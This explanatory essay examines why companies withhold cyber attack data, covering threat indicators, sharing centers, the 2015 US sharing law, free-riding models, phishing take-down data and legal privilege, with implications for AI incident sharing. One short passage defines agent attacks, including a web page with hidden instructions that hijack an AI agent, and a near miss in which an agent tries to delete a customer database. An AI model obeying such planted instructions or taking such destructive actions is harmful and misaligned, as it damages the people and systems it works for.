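# Why organizations withhold attack data, and what that means for sharing AI incidents

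## Attack data and who exchanges it

Cyber threat information is anything that helps an organization spot, judge or respond to attacks on its computer systems. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term for everything from a single suspicious web address to a long report on a criminal group.

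Much attack data comes from victims. A company that investigates a break-in learns things about the attacker that other companies could use, but many companies don't share what they learn. The US government and US industries have spent 28 years encouraging them to share it, through membership organizations, common data formats and legal protection. Companies that build and run AI systems now hold similar records of people using their models for harm, of attacks on AI agents, and of harmful acts by agents.

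### What an intrusion leaves behind

In an invented example, an accounts clerk at a hospital-bed maker with 400 staff opens an email with the subject line "Revised invoice" and runs the attached file. The file installs a program that contacts a domain the attacker registered the week before, giving the attacker control of the clerk's computer. Over the next nine days, the attacker finds an administrator's password, moves to the file server, copies the payroll records and customer contracts, encrypts the originals and demands payment. A security contractor then works backward through the logs and collects four kinds of material.

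| What remains | In this case | Who could use it | How quickly it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | The file's fingerprint, the domain name and its numerical address, the email's subject line | Any organization with a firewall or a mail filter | Often within days, though a few turn up again after a year |
| Attack method | An invoice email, then a stolen administrator password, then copying before encryption | Organizations whose staff can write detection rules or change how systems work | Months or years |
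| Incident narrative | A day-by-day account, including a warning that nobody read | Similar companies, insurers, regulators, researchers | Slowly |
| List of victims | Employees and customers in the stolen files, plus two other firms whose data sat on the attacker's server | The people and firms on the list | Urgent until they have changed their passwords and warned their banks |

An indicator is a technical trace of an attack that others can search for or block. The file fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, so that identical files always give the same string. Another hospital supplier could load the hash into its mail filter in minutes. It could also search last month's logs for the hash to find out whether the same attacker had already targeted it. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) stress that recipients also need context,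 such as which attacker used the indicator, at what stage and how recently, in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, a reference document from the internet standards body IETF. Without that context, recipients can't tell whether to block something or only monitor it.

Attackers can also change the traces that defenders look for, some much more easily than others. Security staff rank these traces in a "Pyramid of Pain" by how hard they are for the attacker to replace. File hashes are at the bottom, since a trivial edit to the file produces a new one. Above them, in order, are numerical (IP) addresses, domain names, the marks an attack leaves on a network or machine, and the attacker's tools. At the top are the attacker's methods, which security staff call "tactics, techniques and procedures", because changing them means planning a different attack.

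Descriptions of attack methods stay useful longer than domain names. The bed maker's attacker will probably have dropped the domain name within a week but may go on stealing administrator passwords for years. These descriptions are scarcer, though, because skilled people take a long time to work out the methods. Paine and colleagues report that in January 2023 the open threat-sharing community AlienVault held nearly 65 million domain names and descriptions of just 631 attacker groups. Domain names are also easier for a small company to use. It can load them as a blocklist, but it may employ nobody who could turn a paragraph about stolen passwords into a working alarm.

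Indicators at the bottom of the pyramid appear and expire in large numbers. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) collected about 1.52 million malicious domains that VirusTotal, a widely used service for checking suspicious files and links, first observed between January and May 2026, or roughly 10,000 a day. Some are legitimate sites that attackers broke into, so blocking them also turns away ordinary visitors and serves no purpose once the owner has cleaned up the site. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains that criminals register for abuse, found that defenders typically deal with a phishing attack within a day of its address reaching a blocklist, after which blocking the address does little.

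Some indicators stay useful for longer. In *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023) studied records from 2018 to 2020 at a company with more than 300,000 employees. Only 5,789 of the roughly 14 million indicators on file appeared in the company's systems. For most types, roughly 70% of those first appeared soon after someone recorded them. The rest first appeared at various times throughout the period, some more than a year after they were recorded, so any expiry date is a compromise. Monitoring email indicators for 38 days would have caught 90% of their sightings.

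Tostes and colleagues also found that hashes stayed relevant for longer than IP addresses. Any old copy of a file still in circulation keeps its hash, while an abandoned IP address may pass to an innocent customer of the same hosting company. The pyramid puts hashes at the bottom because it ranks indicators by how easily attackers can change them, and an attacker can swap a file in a minute.

The items in the last two rows of the table are awkward to share. The narrative would teach other companies the most, but it records the bed maker's own mistakes. The list of victims contains people's names, and it is very useful to those people but almost useless to anyone else.

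### Sharing, reporting and response

Writers often confuse three of the bed maker's tasks: incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. On the first night, the company responds to the incident by disconnecting the file server, resetting every password and calling in the contractor. If the law requires it, the company then reports the incident by telling a regulator that payroll records have gone. Later it shares information by sending the hash, the domain name and a description of the attack method to a circle of hospital suppliers who do the same when attackers hit them.

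The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 12, 2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. The Forum (FMF) is the body through which leading AI developers share threat information. The brief describes sharing as a continuing exchange in many directions, which depends on trust and which people enter before anything in particular has happened. Reporting runs one way, normally from a company to an authority, after a defined event. The law usually requires the report, although a company may also report by choice. Response happens in real time, led by the affected company, to contain the damage and recover.

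The Forum argues that companies will sensibly contribute less to a sharing group if a contribution can trigger a legal duty to report. A reporting deadline that assumes the investigation is finished produces unreliable reports, and a law that requires companies to report does not provide staff to act on what they submit. The Forum also wants lower-severity events to go through voluntary channels, arguing that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious cases among minor ones and discourage early warnings.

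The members the Forum names are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that broad reporting duties would bind. That gives it an interest in the outcome, so its case for narrow duties deserves somewhat less weight. The point about sharing groups is more convincing, because any company that risks a penalty for candor has the same reason to withhold information, whatever its industry.

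AI incidents require a few more terms. A developer is the company that builds an AI model. A deployer is the organization that runs the model in a product or workflow, such as a bank with an automated help desk. A misuse indicator is a trace of someone using an AI system for harm, such as a cluster of accounts that all ask for help with the same fraudulent email. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools. In an agent attack, the agent is either the target, as when a web page hides instructions that hijack it, or the attacker. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when an agent tries to delete a customer database but lacks permission.

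### From one planned center to many groups

Organized sharing in the United States goes back to May 1998, when the Clinton Administration (1998) published a white paper on Presidential Decision Directive 63, its policy for protecting power, banking, telecommunications and other critical infrastructure. The paper told officials to encourage companies to set up a single private "information sharing and analysis center". The center would gather reports from companies, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. It would also relay government warnings to companies.

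Companies were to decide the design themselves. The white paper suggested that they borrow from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, by creating a center that had technical expertise and baseline statistics but no role in regulation or law enforcement. The government already recognized the main objections to sharing, and an annex ordered studies of the liability that companies might incur, other legal obstacles, and ways to protect trade secrets.

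The single center was never created, and industries formed their own instead. By 2018 there were more than 20, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018). An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a member organization, usually for one industry, that collects threat information and passes it on.

Some companies do not fit neatly into one industry. In February 2015 President Obama signed an executive order encouraging a looser kind of group, the Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (Federal Register, 2015). Its members could come together by sector, region or "any other affinity". Sedenberg and Dempsey list groups for legal services, sports, Maryland and Southern California.

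Later that year, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which gives legal protection to companies that share specified threat data. Its first ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated short renewals with lapses. The 2015 Act is next due to expire on December 11, 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

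The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he has not seen "too much change" in sharing, though newcomers may have stayed away. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would still like Congress to add new ones, for instance for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model to copy its abilities.

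### The promise and the complaint

Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, coined the usual slogan for sharing attack data, which Johnson and colleagues quote: "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Finding an indicator can take an analyst days, while copying it takes almost no effort, and Paine and colleagues estimate that one well-distributed indicator may protect thousands of organizations. Some of them don't need to receive it themselves, because if the company that filters a firm's web traffic blocks the malicious domain from the bed maker's case, a clerk there can click on the same invoice without harm.

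Paine and colleagues give the example of APT33, a group that security companies believe works for a state. Investigators from industry and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compiled a list of the group's traces and sent it to public and private organizations so they could search their networks and block further attempts. The list contained nine hashes and email subject lines, five IP addresses and seven domain names. In November 2021, US, UK and Australian agencies added eight more hashes, three more addresses and an account of the group's methods. The example suggests that a useful warning may need little data, though Paine and colleagues don't say how many attacks the list stopped.

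Complaints that sharing falls short of this promise are almost as old as the ISACs. In February 2001 the Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises Congress, listed the private sector's ability and willingness to share information with the government among the open issues of the 1998 directive. Seventeen years later Sedenberg and Dempsey, who interviewed 16 practitioners and experts, reported that companies told the government relatively little and that what the government sent back was out of date or gave them nothing to act on. Classification is part of the reason. Johnson and colleagues explain that a company often can't use a classified warning unless it pays for staff with security clearances. Cuts in staff and funding may now be adding to the problem. Daniel blames them for a drop in alerts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency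 that shares its initials with the 2015 Act.

Sixteen interviews are weak evidence about a whole country. But Sedenberg and Dempsey question whether companies were short of data in the first place, and a larger survey would not remove that doubt. At the company that Tostes and colleagues studied, fewer than one stored indicator in 2,000 ever matched anything, so a few million more would have helped it little. Recipients lack recent information, with context, about attackers who might plausibly target them, and often only the last victim's security staff have it.

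Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded that the 2015 Act had done little to improve sharing, because Congress focused on companies' fear of lawsuits and paid little attention to trust, incentives, reciprocity and quality. Rivals can evidently share when those are in place. Well before the Act, antivirus companies agreed to give one another their virus signatures, the patterns their products use to recognize malicious files, and to compete instead on ease of use and customer support.

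## The business reasons for keeping attack data private

A company that shares attack data bears the burden of sharing, while other companies get most of the benefit. When the hospital-bed maker sends its circle of suppliers the attacker's domain name, another supplier can block the domain and avoid a break-in, but the bed maker has already lost its files. It hopes the others will share their own data one day, but they can use its data without doing so, which economists call free-riding.

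### What sharing costs the giver

The most obvious reason to keep attack data private is the staff time needed to share it. Describing an attack method takes especially long, and some groups want the account in a standard vocabulary. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, list this time among the drawbacks of disclosure, along with damage to a company's reputation, share price and dealings with partners. Disclosure also carries legal risk.

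They cite two studies in which companies lost market value after publicly announcing a breach. A confidential message to a dozen suppliers would do that kind of damage only if it leaked.

Shared security information does sometimes leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from 2003 involving CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws. In one, the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, accusing it of passing NGSS's findings to outsiders, including potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems program and posted the details to a public mailing list.

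Shared attack data may help a rival even if it never leaks. A company that knows how to stop an attack has a reason to keep quiet if a break-in at a competitor would bring it new customers.

Sharing can also alert the attacker. *Ethical Dilemmas in Take-down Research*, by Moore and Clayton, describes free software kits for building fake bank websites. The kits secretly sent a copy of every stolen password to email accounts run by a gang called "Mr Brain". Many security specialists already knew this when the company Netcraft blogged about it. Moore and Clayton suspect the post hampered the police, who could otherwise have found many victims' details in one place.

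It is hard to tell from surveys which of these reasons matters most. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 InformationWeek survey that asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48% of respondents said nobody, and fewer than 10% said an ISAC. These answers suggest that sharing was rare at the time, but we can't tell from them why. Some of the incidents were probably too trivial to mention, and many companies may have had no ISAC to join.

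Lists of barriers are easier to find than counts of how many companies face each one. Tosh and colleagues, for example, list fear for reputation, a lack of incentives and free-riding, but don't rank them. A survey that counted them would still depend on who filled it in, since a lawyer may name liability where an analyst names lack of time. The most secretive companies are also the least likely to reply, and few managers would admit to hoping that a competitor gets hacked. A survey also can't show what would happen if a barrier disappeared. Companies may sincerely name lawsuits as an obstacle and still share little once the law protects them, as seems to have happened after the 2015 Act.

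### Does competition discourage sharing?

Economists have come at the question from the other side, by working out what a company would do if it cared only about its own profit. Gordon and colleagues model two firms, each with one set of data to protect, such as its customer records. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security so as to minimize the following sum:

*chance of a breach × loss from a breach + security spending*

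Each extra dollar of security spending lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. When a firm shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the firm it shares with. Gordon and colleagues leave out any profit a firm might make from a rival's breach, because they want to know whether sharing would fail even without that incentive.

In one of their numerical examples, the first firm would spend 10 on security alone, and the second would spend 8. If the first shares a quarter of what its spending produces and the second shares half, the first can cut its spending to just under 7 and the second to about 6.3, and both stay as safe as before. Together they save almost 5 out of 18. In other versions of the model, sharing makes a firm safer, or slightly less safe if the firm cuts its own budget far enough, but it always lowers the firm's total expected costs.

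The arrangement is unstable, however. Suppose the first firm stops sharing while the second continues. The second firm goes back to spending 8, and half of that benefits the first firm, which now needs to spend only 6. Withholding saves the first firm money because the second, receiving less help, spends more on its own security and so has more to pass on. The second firm can make the same calculation. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium, an outcome where neither firm gains by changing course alone, is for both to share nothing.

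This reasoning assumes that companies adjust their security budgets to what they receive from others. That is plausible for two large companies with research teams, but the bed maker won't cut its budget because someone sent it a domain name. Free-riding can occur without this assumption, as long as sharing burdens the giver. In practice, sharing takes staff time and can damage the giver's reputation, but the model leaves out both.

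A rule that forced the firms to share would solve only part of the problem. In the same example, the two firms would spend a total of about 13, though about 15 would be best for them jointly, because neither considers how its spending protects the other. Gordon and colleagues show that a sharing center could correct both the lack of sharing and the underspending by billing each member for the other members' losses and paying it a fixed credit. In this example, the first firm would receive a credit of about 2.6 and owe 250 whenever the second suffered a breach. Companies seem unlikely to sign such a contract, and the center would also need to know how each member's spending affects its risk.

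Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms with competing products decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares loses some customers if the information leaks. But sharing also makes the rival's product more attractive, because customers have more trust in a company that they know is learning from others' experience. The rival can then charge more, which lets the firm that shared charge more as well. Each firm shares until the expected harm from leaks outweighs this gain, so both share some information but never all of it.

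The effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes, since a price war would then hurt both firms more. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore conclude that tougher competition can increase sharing, as long as one firm's security spending doesn't draw too many customers away from the other. Gordon and colleagues instead expect competition to give firms one more reason to withhold data. They leave rivalry out of their equations, but they note that members of sharing groups worry about giving competitors an advantage.

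The disagreement is about whether customers notice that a firm shares attack data. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share nothing if sharing reduces demand for the rival's product instead of raising it. The model also implies that two firms whose products don't compete would share nothing, because the only reward for sharing comes through the rival's prices. This is odd, since two hospitals a thousand miles apart have little to lose by helping each other. The argument best fits companies that sell security products, because their customers care whether they share attack data. A hospital that buys beds is unlikely to know which sharing groups the manufacturer has joined.

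Laube and Böhme (2017) surveyed the research that followed in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*. They report that organizations often share less information than would be best for society, because each decides in its own interest. They also found that many theorists assume sharing is beneficial, often without supporting data.

In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to computer security, including some on sharing, and concluded that practitioners hardly use the results. Many of the models require a company to know things it can't know, such as an attacker's abilities and aims. The models are more useful for explaining why sharing fails than for predicting how much a particular company will share.

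### A game with two firms

In a simple example of the basic conflict, two firms each hold attack data worth 10 to the other, and each loses 4 by sharing its own. The table shows the result for one firm.

| | The other firm shares | The other firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |
| This firm withholds | 10 | 0 |

Each firm gets 6 if both share and 0 if both withhold. But each does better by withholding, whatever the other does. A firm that withholds gets 10 instead of 6 if the other shares, and 0 instead of −4 if the other withholds. Two firms that reason this way both withhold and end up with 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Naghizadeh and Liu use the same structure to model sharing groups.

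Sharing becomes more valuable as a group grows, but each firm is still tempted to withhold its own data. Suppose each firm's data is worth 10 to every other member, and a firm loses 4 by sharing. In a group of ten where the other nine share, a firm that shares gets 9 × 10 − 4 = 86 and a firm that withholds gets 90. In practice, the gain from a larger group would be smaller because the companies' data would overlap.

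Real firms deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish one another for withholding data. Suppose two firms share until one withholds, after which neither shares again. Let *w* be the weight that a firm puts on the next round relative to the current one. If *w* is 0.8, a gain of 10 in the next round counts as much as a gain of 8 now. A firm that is short of cash, or that expects the group to break up soon, has a lower *w*.

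Sharing in every round is worth 6 + 6*w* + 6*w*² + … = 6 / (1 − *w*), while withholding brings 10 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good if 6 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 10, or *w* ≥ 0.4. That threshold is the cost of sharing divided by the benefit, 4 / 10, and the same rule holds for other values as long as the benefit exceeds the cost.

Now suppose the two firms are rivals, and helping the other costs the giver another 3 in lost business. This raises the total cost to 7 and the threshold to 0.7. A firm with a *w* of 0.5 would share with a company in another industry but not with a competitor.

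### When nobody can see who is withholding

The threat to stop sharing works only if a firm can tell when its partner is withholding data. When a supplier sends the bed maker nothing for a month, it may be hiding a break-in or it may have had none to report. If the bed maker can never tell which, withholding has no consequences, and sharing collapses no matter how much the firms care about the future.

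Naghizadeh and Liu point out that monitoring will always be imperfect, because the purpose of a sharing group is to get companies to reveal information that outsiders can't check. They consider an independent monitor, such as a government agency or a research group, that publishes a rating of how fully each member shares. The monitor would sometimes accuse an honest firm and sometimes miss one that was hiding something.

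Such errors can make sharing much harder to sustain. Suppose the rating wrongly flags an honest firm 10% of the time and catches a withholding firm 80% of the time, and that any flag ends the sharing for good. The threshold for *w* then rises from 0.4 to about 0.57 in the two-firm game, and from 0.7 to about 0.93 for the rivals, which few companies would meet. Even if both firms always share, a false alarm will end the arrangement after about five rounds on average.

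The firms can respond less drastically. In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's examples, when a rating flags only one firm, later rounds favor the other, which penalizes the flagged firm without ending the sharing. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that firms can sustain nearly full sharing even with an error-prone public rating, if they are patient enough.

A public rating helps because everyone sees the same result and can react to it together. Private suspicions are harder to act on. If the bed maker wrongly suspects a supplier and stops sharing, the supplier sees only that the bed maker has broken the agreement. Naghizadeh and Liu show that cooperation can survive in this case too, if members can tell one another whom they suspect.

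These proofs show that a workable arrangement exists, but not that anyone would pay for the monitor or that managers with quarterly targets are patient enough for it to work. Some groups instead require every member to contribute.

### Phishing lists that companies kept to themselves

The best measurements of how much harm withholding data does come from the fight against phishing sites, which imitate a bank's website to steal customers' passwords. Banks hire specialist "take-down" companies to remove these sites, and each company keeps its own list of the sites it finds. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, compared six months of lists from several sources, including two take-down companies, and tracked how long each site stayed online. They signed non-disclosure agreements to get the companies' lists, so they could see which sites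 a company had missed, which the companies themselves could not.

*The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) reports that one large take-down company with 54 client banks knew of 9,008 sites that impersonated its clients between October 2007 and March 2008. Others in the industry knew of 5,962 more, so the company missed about 40% of the known sites it was supposed to remove.

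| Who knew about the site | Number of sites | Average time online |
|---|---|---|
| Only this company | 4,118 | 17 hours |
| This company first, others later | 577 | 44 hours |
| Others first, this company about 50 hours later | 4,313 | 56 hours |
| Only others | 5,962 | 112 hours |

Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason the sites the company missed stayed up longer, because the gap also appears between sites of the same technical type in Clayton's (2008) conference slides, *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"?*. Fake pages on free web-hosting services lasted 4.3 hours on average when the company they imitated knew about them, and 114.7 hours when it didn't. For pages on hacked machines, the averages were 3.5 and 103.8 hours.

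The researchers then put a dollar figure on the delays. They used traffic summaries left on hacked servers to estimate how many people visited a typical phishing site, and files that some of the criminals had left exposed to estimate how many gave real passwords. By these estimates, sharing might have prevented about $330 million a year in fraud against the two companies' client banks. The dollar figure is much less certain than the delays, and it describes phishing as it was 18 years ago.

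Sharing would have helped one company much more than the other. Clayton estimates that over six months it would have cut the amount at risk at the first company's banks from $276 million to $113 million, but at the second company's banks only from $32 million to $28.5 million. In the two-firm game, both sides gain the same amount, but here the second company would have greatly improved its competitor's product and got little in return. Clayton cautions that the second company's list may not really have been better, because the first company had bigger clients and companies missed a larger share of the sites that targeted big banks.

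Eric Olson, a vice president of the take-down company Cyveillance, made the commercial objection in a comment on *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study. He argued that finding phishing sites quickly takes staff, technology and a lot of money. If the best companies had to give their findings to weaker competitors, he said, they would move into other businesses and leave banks with the worst companies.

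Antivirus companies share what they find, which gives some reason to doubt this, although Olson rejected the comparison. They too used to boast about how many viruses they could detect. They agreed to share in 1993, after several of them put out press releases claiming that competitors had missed a new virus, and they were still sharing when Moore and colleagues wrote in 2009.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore proposed a way around the free-riding problem. Take-down companies would send their lists to a trusted third party, which would record who found each site and when. An auditor would work out who had helped whom. Suppose 500 fake sites imitate company A's client bank, and A finds 400 of them while company B finds the other 100. Another 500 imitate B's client, and B finds 300 of them while A finds the other 200. B has received 100 more useful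 addresses than it has given, so it pays A a finder's fee for each of the extra 100.

Companies could cheat by copying a site from the shared list and claiming they had found it themselves. Moore suggested planting a few fake addresses in the list to catch them. Readers of the post thought of other ways to cheat, such as flooding the list with untested addresses or even setting up phishing sites to "discover" them. A commenter from the take-down company PhishLabs doubted that anyone would go that far, but said a more practical obstacle was that many take-down companies get their raw data from internet providers under contracts that forbid them to pass it on.

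The finder's fee depends on having data that an outsider can check. An auditor can count web addresses, check their timestamps and confirm that they lead to fake bank websites. Nobody could verify the bed maker's account of how it overlooked a warning in this way, because only the bed maker knows what it has left out.

The proposal didn't persuade the take-down companies. In April 2009 Threatpost reported the researchers' complaint that the companies were still refusing to share. Moore and Clayton had hoped that the banks would insist on sharing, since they were paying for the service and would all benefit. But banks also neglected threats they had in common. Criminals used websites to recruit people to launder money from hacked accounts, and it was hard to tell which bank a given site would hurt. Moore and colleagues found that no bank or take-down company actively pursued these sites, which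 stayed online for an average of 308 hours.

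## Lawsuits, regulators and the US law meant to protect sharing

Sedenberg and Dempsey recount that when Congress was debating how to get companies to share attack data, companies repeatedly cited fear of liability, mostly under privacy laws, as their main reason for withholding it. Policymakers accepted this explanation, and Congress then passed the 2015 Act. But "liability" covers several risks, and a law can remove one without reducing the others.

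### What companies fear

The bed maker's most obvious risk is a lawsuit over the break-in itself. Employees could sue it for failing to protect their payroll records. If it were listed on a stock exchange, shareholders could claim that managers had misled them about its security. Sharing can supply evidence for these claims, because in US lawsuits each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. If the bed maker tells its circle of suppliers about the warning that nobody read, the employees' lawyers can ask for that message.

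A company can also face a lawsuit over the sharing itself. In 2006 an email marketer, e360 Insight, sued Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam senders, for putting it on one. A US court awarded e360 $11.7 million after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. By 2011 the appeals court had cut the award to $3, but few companies would go through five years of litigation to share a blocklist.

Companies also worry that what they tell one government agency will reach another that can punish them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, quote a regulator who says many lawyers assume this will happen. One lawyer told them that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, often asks for whatever a company has given to other agencies.

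Such fears became more plausible because of a dispute between the law firm Covington & Burling and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Hackers had broken into Covington's network, and the SEC demanded the names of clients whose files the hackers might have seen. In 2023 a judge ordered the firm to name seven of those clients. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) say the SEC's approach departed from how the federal government has traditionally treated victims of cybercrime.

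Contracts can also prevent sharing. The bed maker may have promised hospitals that it would keep their information confidential, as many take-down companies had promised the internet providers that supplied them. Some contracts instead require disclosure. After a breach involving credit card data, the card industry's rules require an investigation by an approved company, and the findings go to the industry's standards council.

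Antitrust law is a concern because the members of a sharing group are often competitors. Bed makers who meet to compare phishing emails don't harm their customers, but they could also discuss prices or agree to stop buying from a software company whose product let the attackers in.

The last fear is of losing attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyers and their clients out of court. The related work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both can extend to a security contractor that is helping the lawyer. A company may lose these protections if it shows the contractor's findings to outsiders, so its lawyers have a reason to withhold the findings from insurers, regulators and other companies.

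### Investigations without a written report

Worries about privilege often determine whether anyone writes a report at all. The evidence comes from 69 interviews that Schwarcz, Wolff, Woods and Rainer Böhme drew on for two papers. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. The interviews took place between 2020 and 2022 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each.

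The researchers also collected the lists of approved law firms and investigators that 24 insurers publish. After an attack, a company with cyber insurance usually calls its insurer's hotline first, and a law firm typically answers. The law firm recommends an investigator from the insurer's list and often hires it on the company's behalf. Four law firms held 38% of all the listings for lawyers, and the most popular one worked with 80% of the insurers, so the habits of a few lawyers affect many investigations.

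The researchers questioned 23 of the lawyers in detail about written reports. None always encouraged the investigator to write one, and about half normally told the investigator not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

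Lawyers shape the reports that do get written. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to describe a particular server as vulnerable. Insurers mostly get their information by phone. According to one broker, lawyers sometimes show them slides during the call but won't let them keep copies or take screenshots.

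Many of the lawyers blamed a 2020 court ruling about the bank Capital One. Hackers had stolen the data of 100 million of its customers the year before. A day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant sent its report first to Debevoise and then to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff. When customers sued, the court ordered Capital One to give them the report because it found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the break-in and had passed the report to technical and management employees, and both facts counted against it.

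Both practices are sensible, because a contractor that already knows the network can start sooner, and technical staff need to know what went wrong to fix it. After the ruling, some lawyers began to insist on contractors with no previous ties to the client and to restrict the findings to a handful of executives. Others stopped asking for written reports. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases used to end with a written report and that at least 75% now end without one.

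This caution looks excessive given the studies Schwarcz and colleagues cite, which show that most incidents never lead to a lawsuit and that relatively few lawsuits reach discovery. They suspect that firms specializing in breaches stress confidentiality partly because it keeps lawyers in charge of the work. But a lawyer who considers only the client's interests could honestly reach the same conclusion, because the client suffers all the harm if a damaging report comes out in court, while much of the benefit from its lessons goes to other companies.

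Interviews can't show how common a practice is, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, and people who declined to take part may work differently. The interviewees also disagreed about whether going without a report does harm. Most of the lawyers thought clients were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, but a sizable minority disagreed. Nobody measured whether companies without a report suffer more break-ins later. The finding that many investigations end without a report is better supported, because lawyers, investigators and insurers all described it despite having different interests.

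The practice probably hinders the sharing of some kinds of attack data more than others. Privilege protects communications but not the facts behind them, so the bed maker gives up little by sharing a file's hash or the attacker's domain name, which it can take straight from its logs. An account of what its staff overlooked is much riskier to put in writing, so there may never be a written account to share.

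Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new kind of confidentiality for incident investigations that wouldn't require a lawyer to be in charge. Confidentiality alone would make it harder for customers to hold a careless company to account, so Schwarcz and colleagues would also require companies to disclose specific technical evidence. Woods and colleagues also suggest that insurers could, without any new law, ask for written reports on small incidents that are unlikely to end in court.

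### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act works differently, by protecting a defined type of information. Its central term is "cyber threat indicator", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits to information "necessary to describe or identify" one or more of the following:

- probing of a system for weaknesses
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a weakness
- the weakness itself
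- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of the stolen data
- any other feature of the threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of "indicator" because it includes attack methods. In the bed maker's case, the domain name would count as part of the attacker's remote control, and the invoice email as a way of tricking a user. The company could also describe how the attacker used the administrator's password and mention that payroll records were among the stolen files. But the definition covers only "necessary" information. Other suppliers can recognize the attack without knowing that someone at the bed maker ignored a warning, so that detail probably isn't covered. Companies must also remove personal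 information that they know isn't directly related to the threat.

The threat has to endanger the security of a computer system or the information on it. Merely breaking a consumer product's terms of service doesn't count, which matters for AI companies that want to report misuse. The Act also covers "defensive measures", such as a rule for detecting the attacker's program, as long as they don't damage or break into other people's systems.

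Section 104 of the Act allows, but does not require, a company to share this information with any other company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, regardless of other laws. State and local governments may take part too. Recipients must respect any lawful limits the sender places on further use.

The best-known protection is against lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator as the Act prescribes. The other protections, in sections 104 and 105, depend a good deal on who receives the data.

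| Risk | Sharing with another company | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must dismiss it | Courts must dismiss it if the company used the Department of Homeland Security's channel or a listed exception |
| An antitrust claim | Exempt, though price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct remain illegal | Doesn't normally arise |
| Loss of privilege | No protection | Sharing doesn't waive privilege |
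| A public-records request | Doesn't normally arise | Exempt from disclosure |
| Use by regulators | No protection for what the other company holds | Regulators can't use the data against the company's lawful activities, but can draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules |

Because of the condition about the Department of Homeland Security, a company that emails an indicator to a contact at the FBI can't count on the protection from lawsuits, though it keeps its privilege and its exemption from public-records requests. The exceptions cover follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, and a regulated company's discussions with its own federal regulator.

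The provision on privilege in section 105 refers only to information that a company provides to the federal government. Schwarcz and colleagues write that it also applies when a company shares with certain information sharing organizations, but a cautious lawyer would assume that sending privileged material to an ISAC could waive the privilege.

### What the Act leaves exposed

The Act's largest gap is that it doesn't prevent lawsuits over the break-in itself. It stops people from suing the bed maker for sharing the attacker's domain name, but employees can still sue over their stolen payroll records. The Act also doesn't stop their lawyers from demanding the messages that the bed maker sent to its circle of suppliers.

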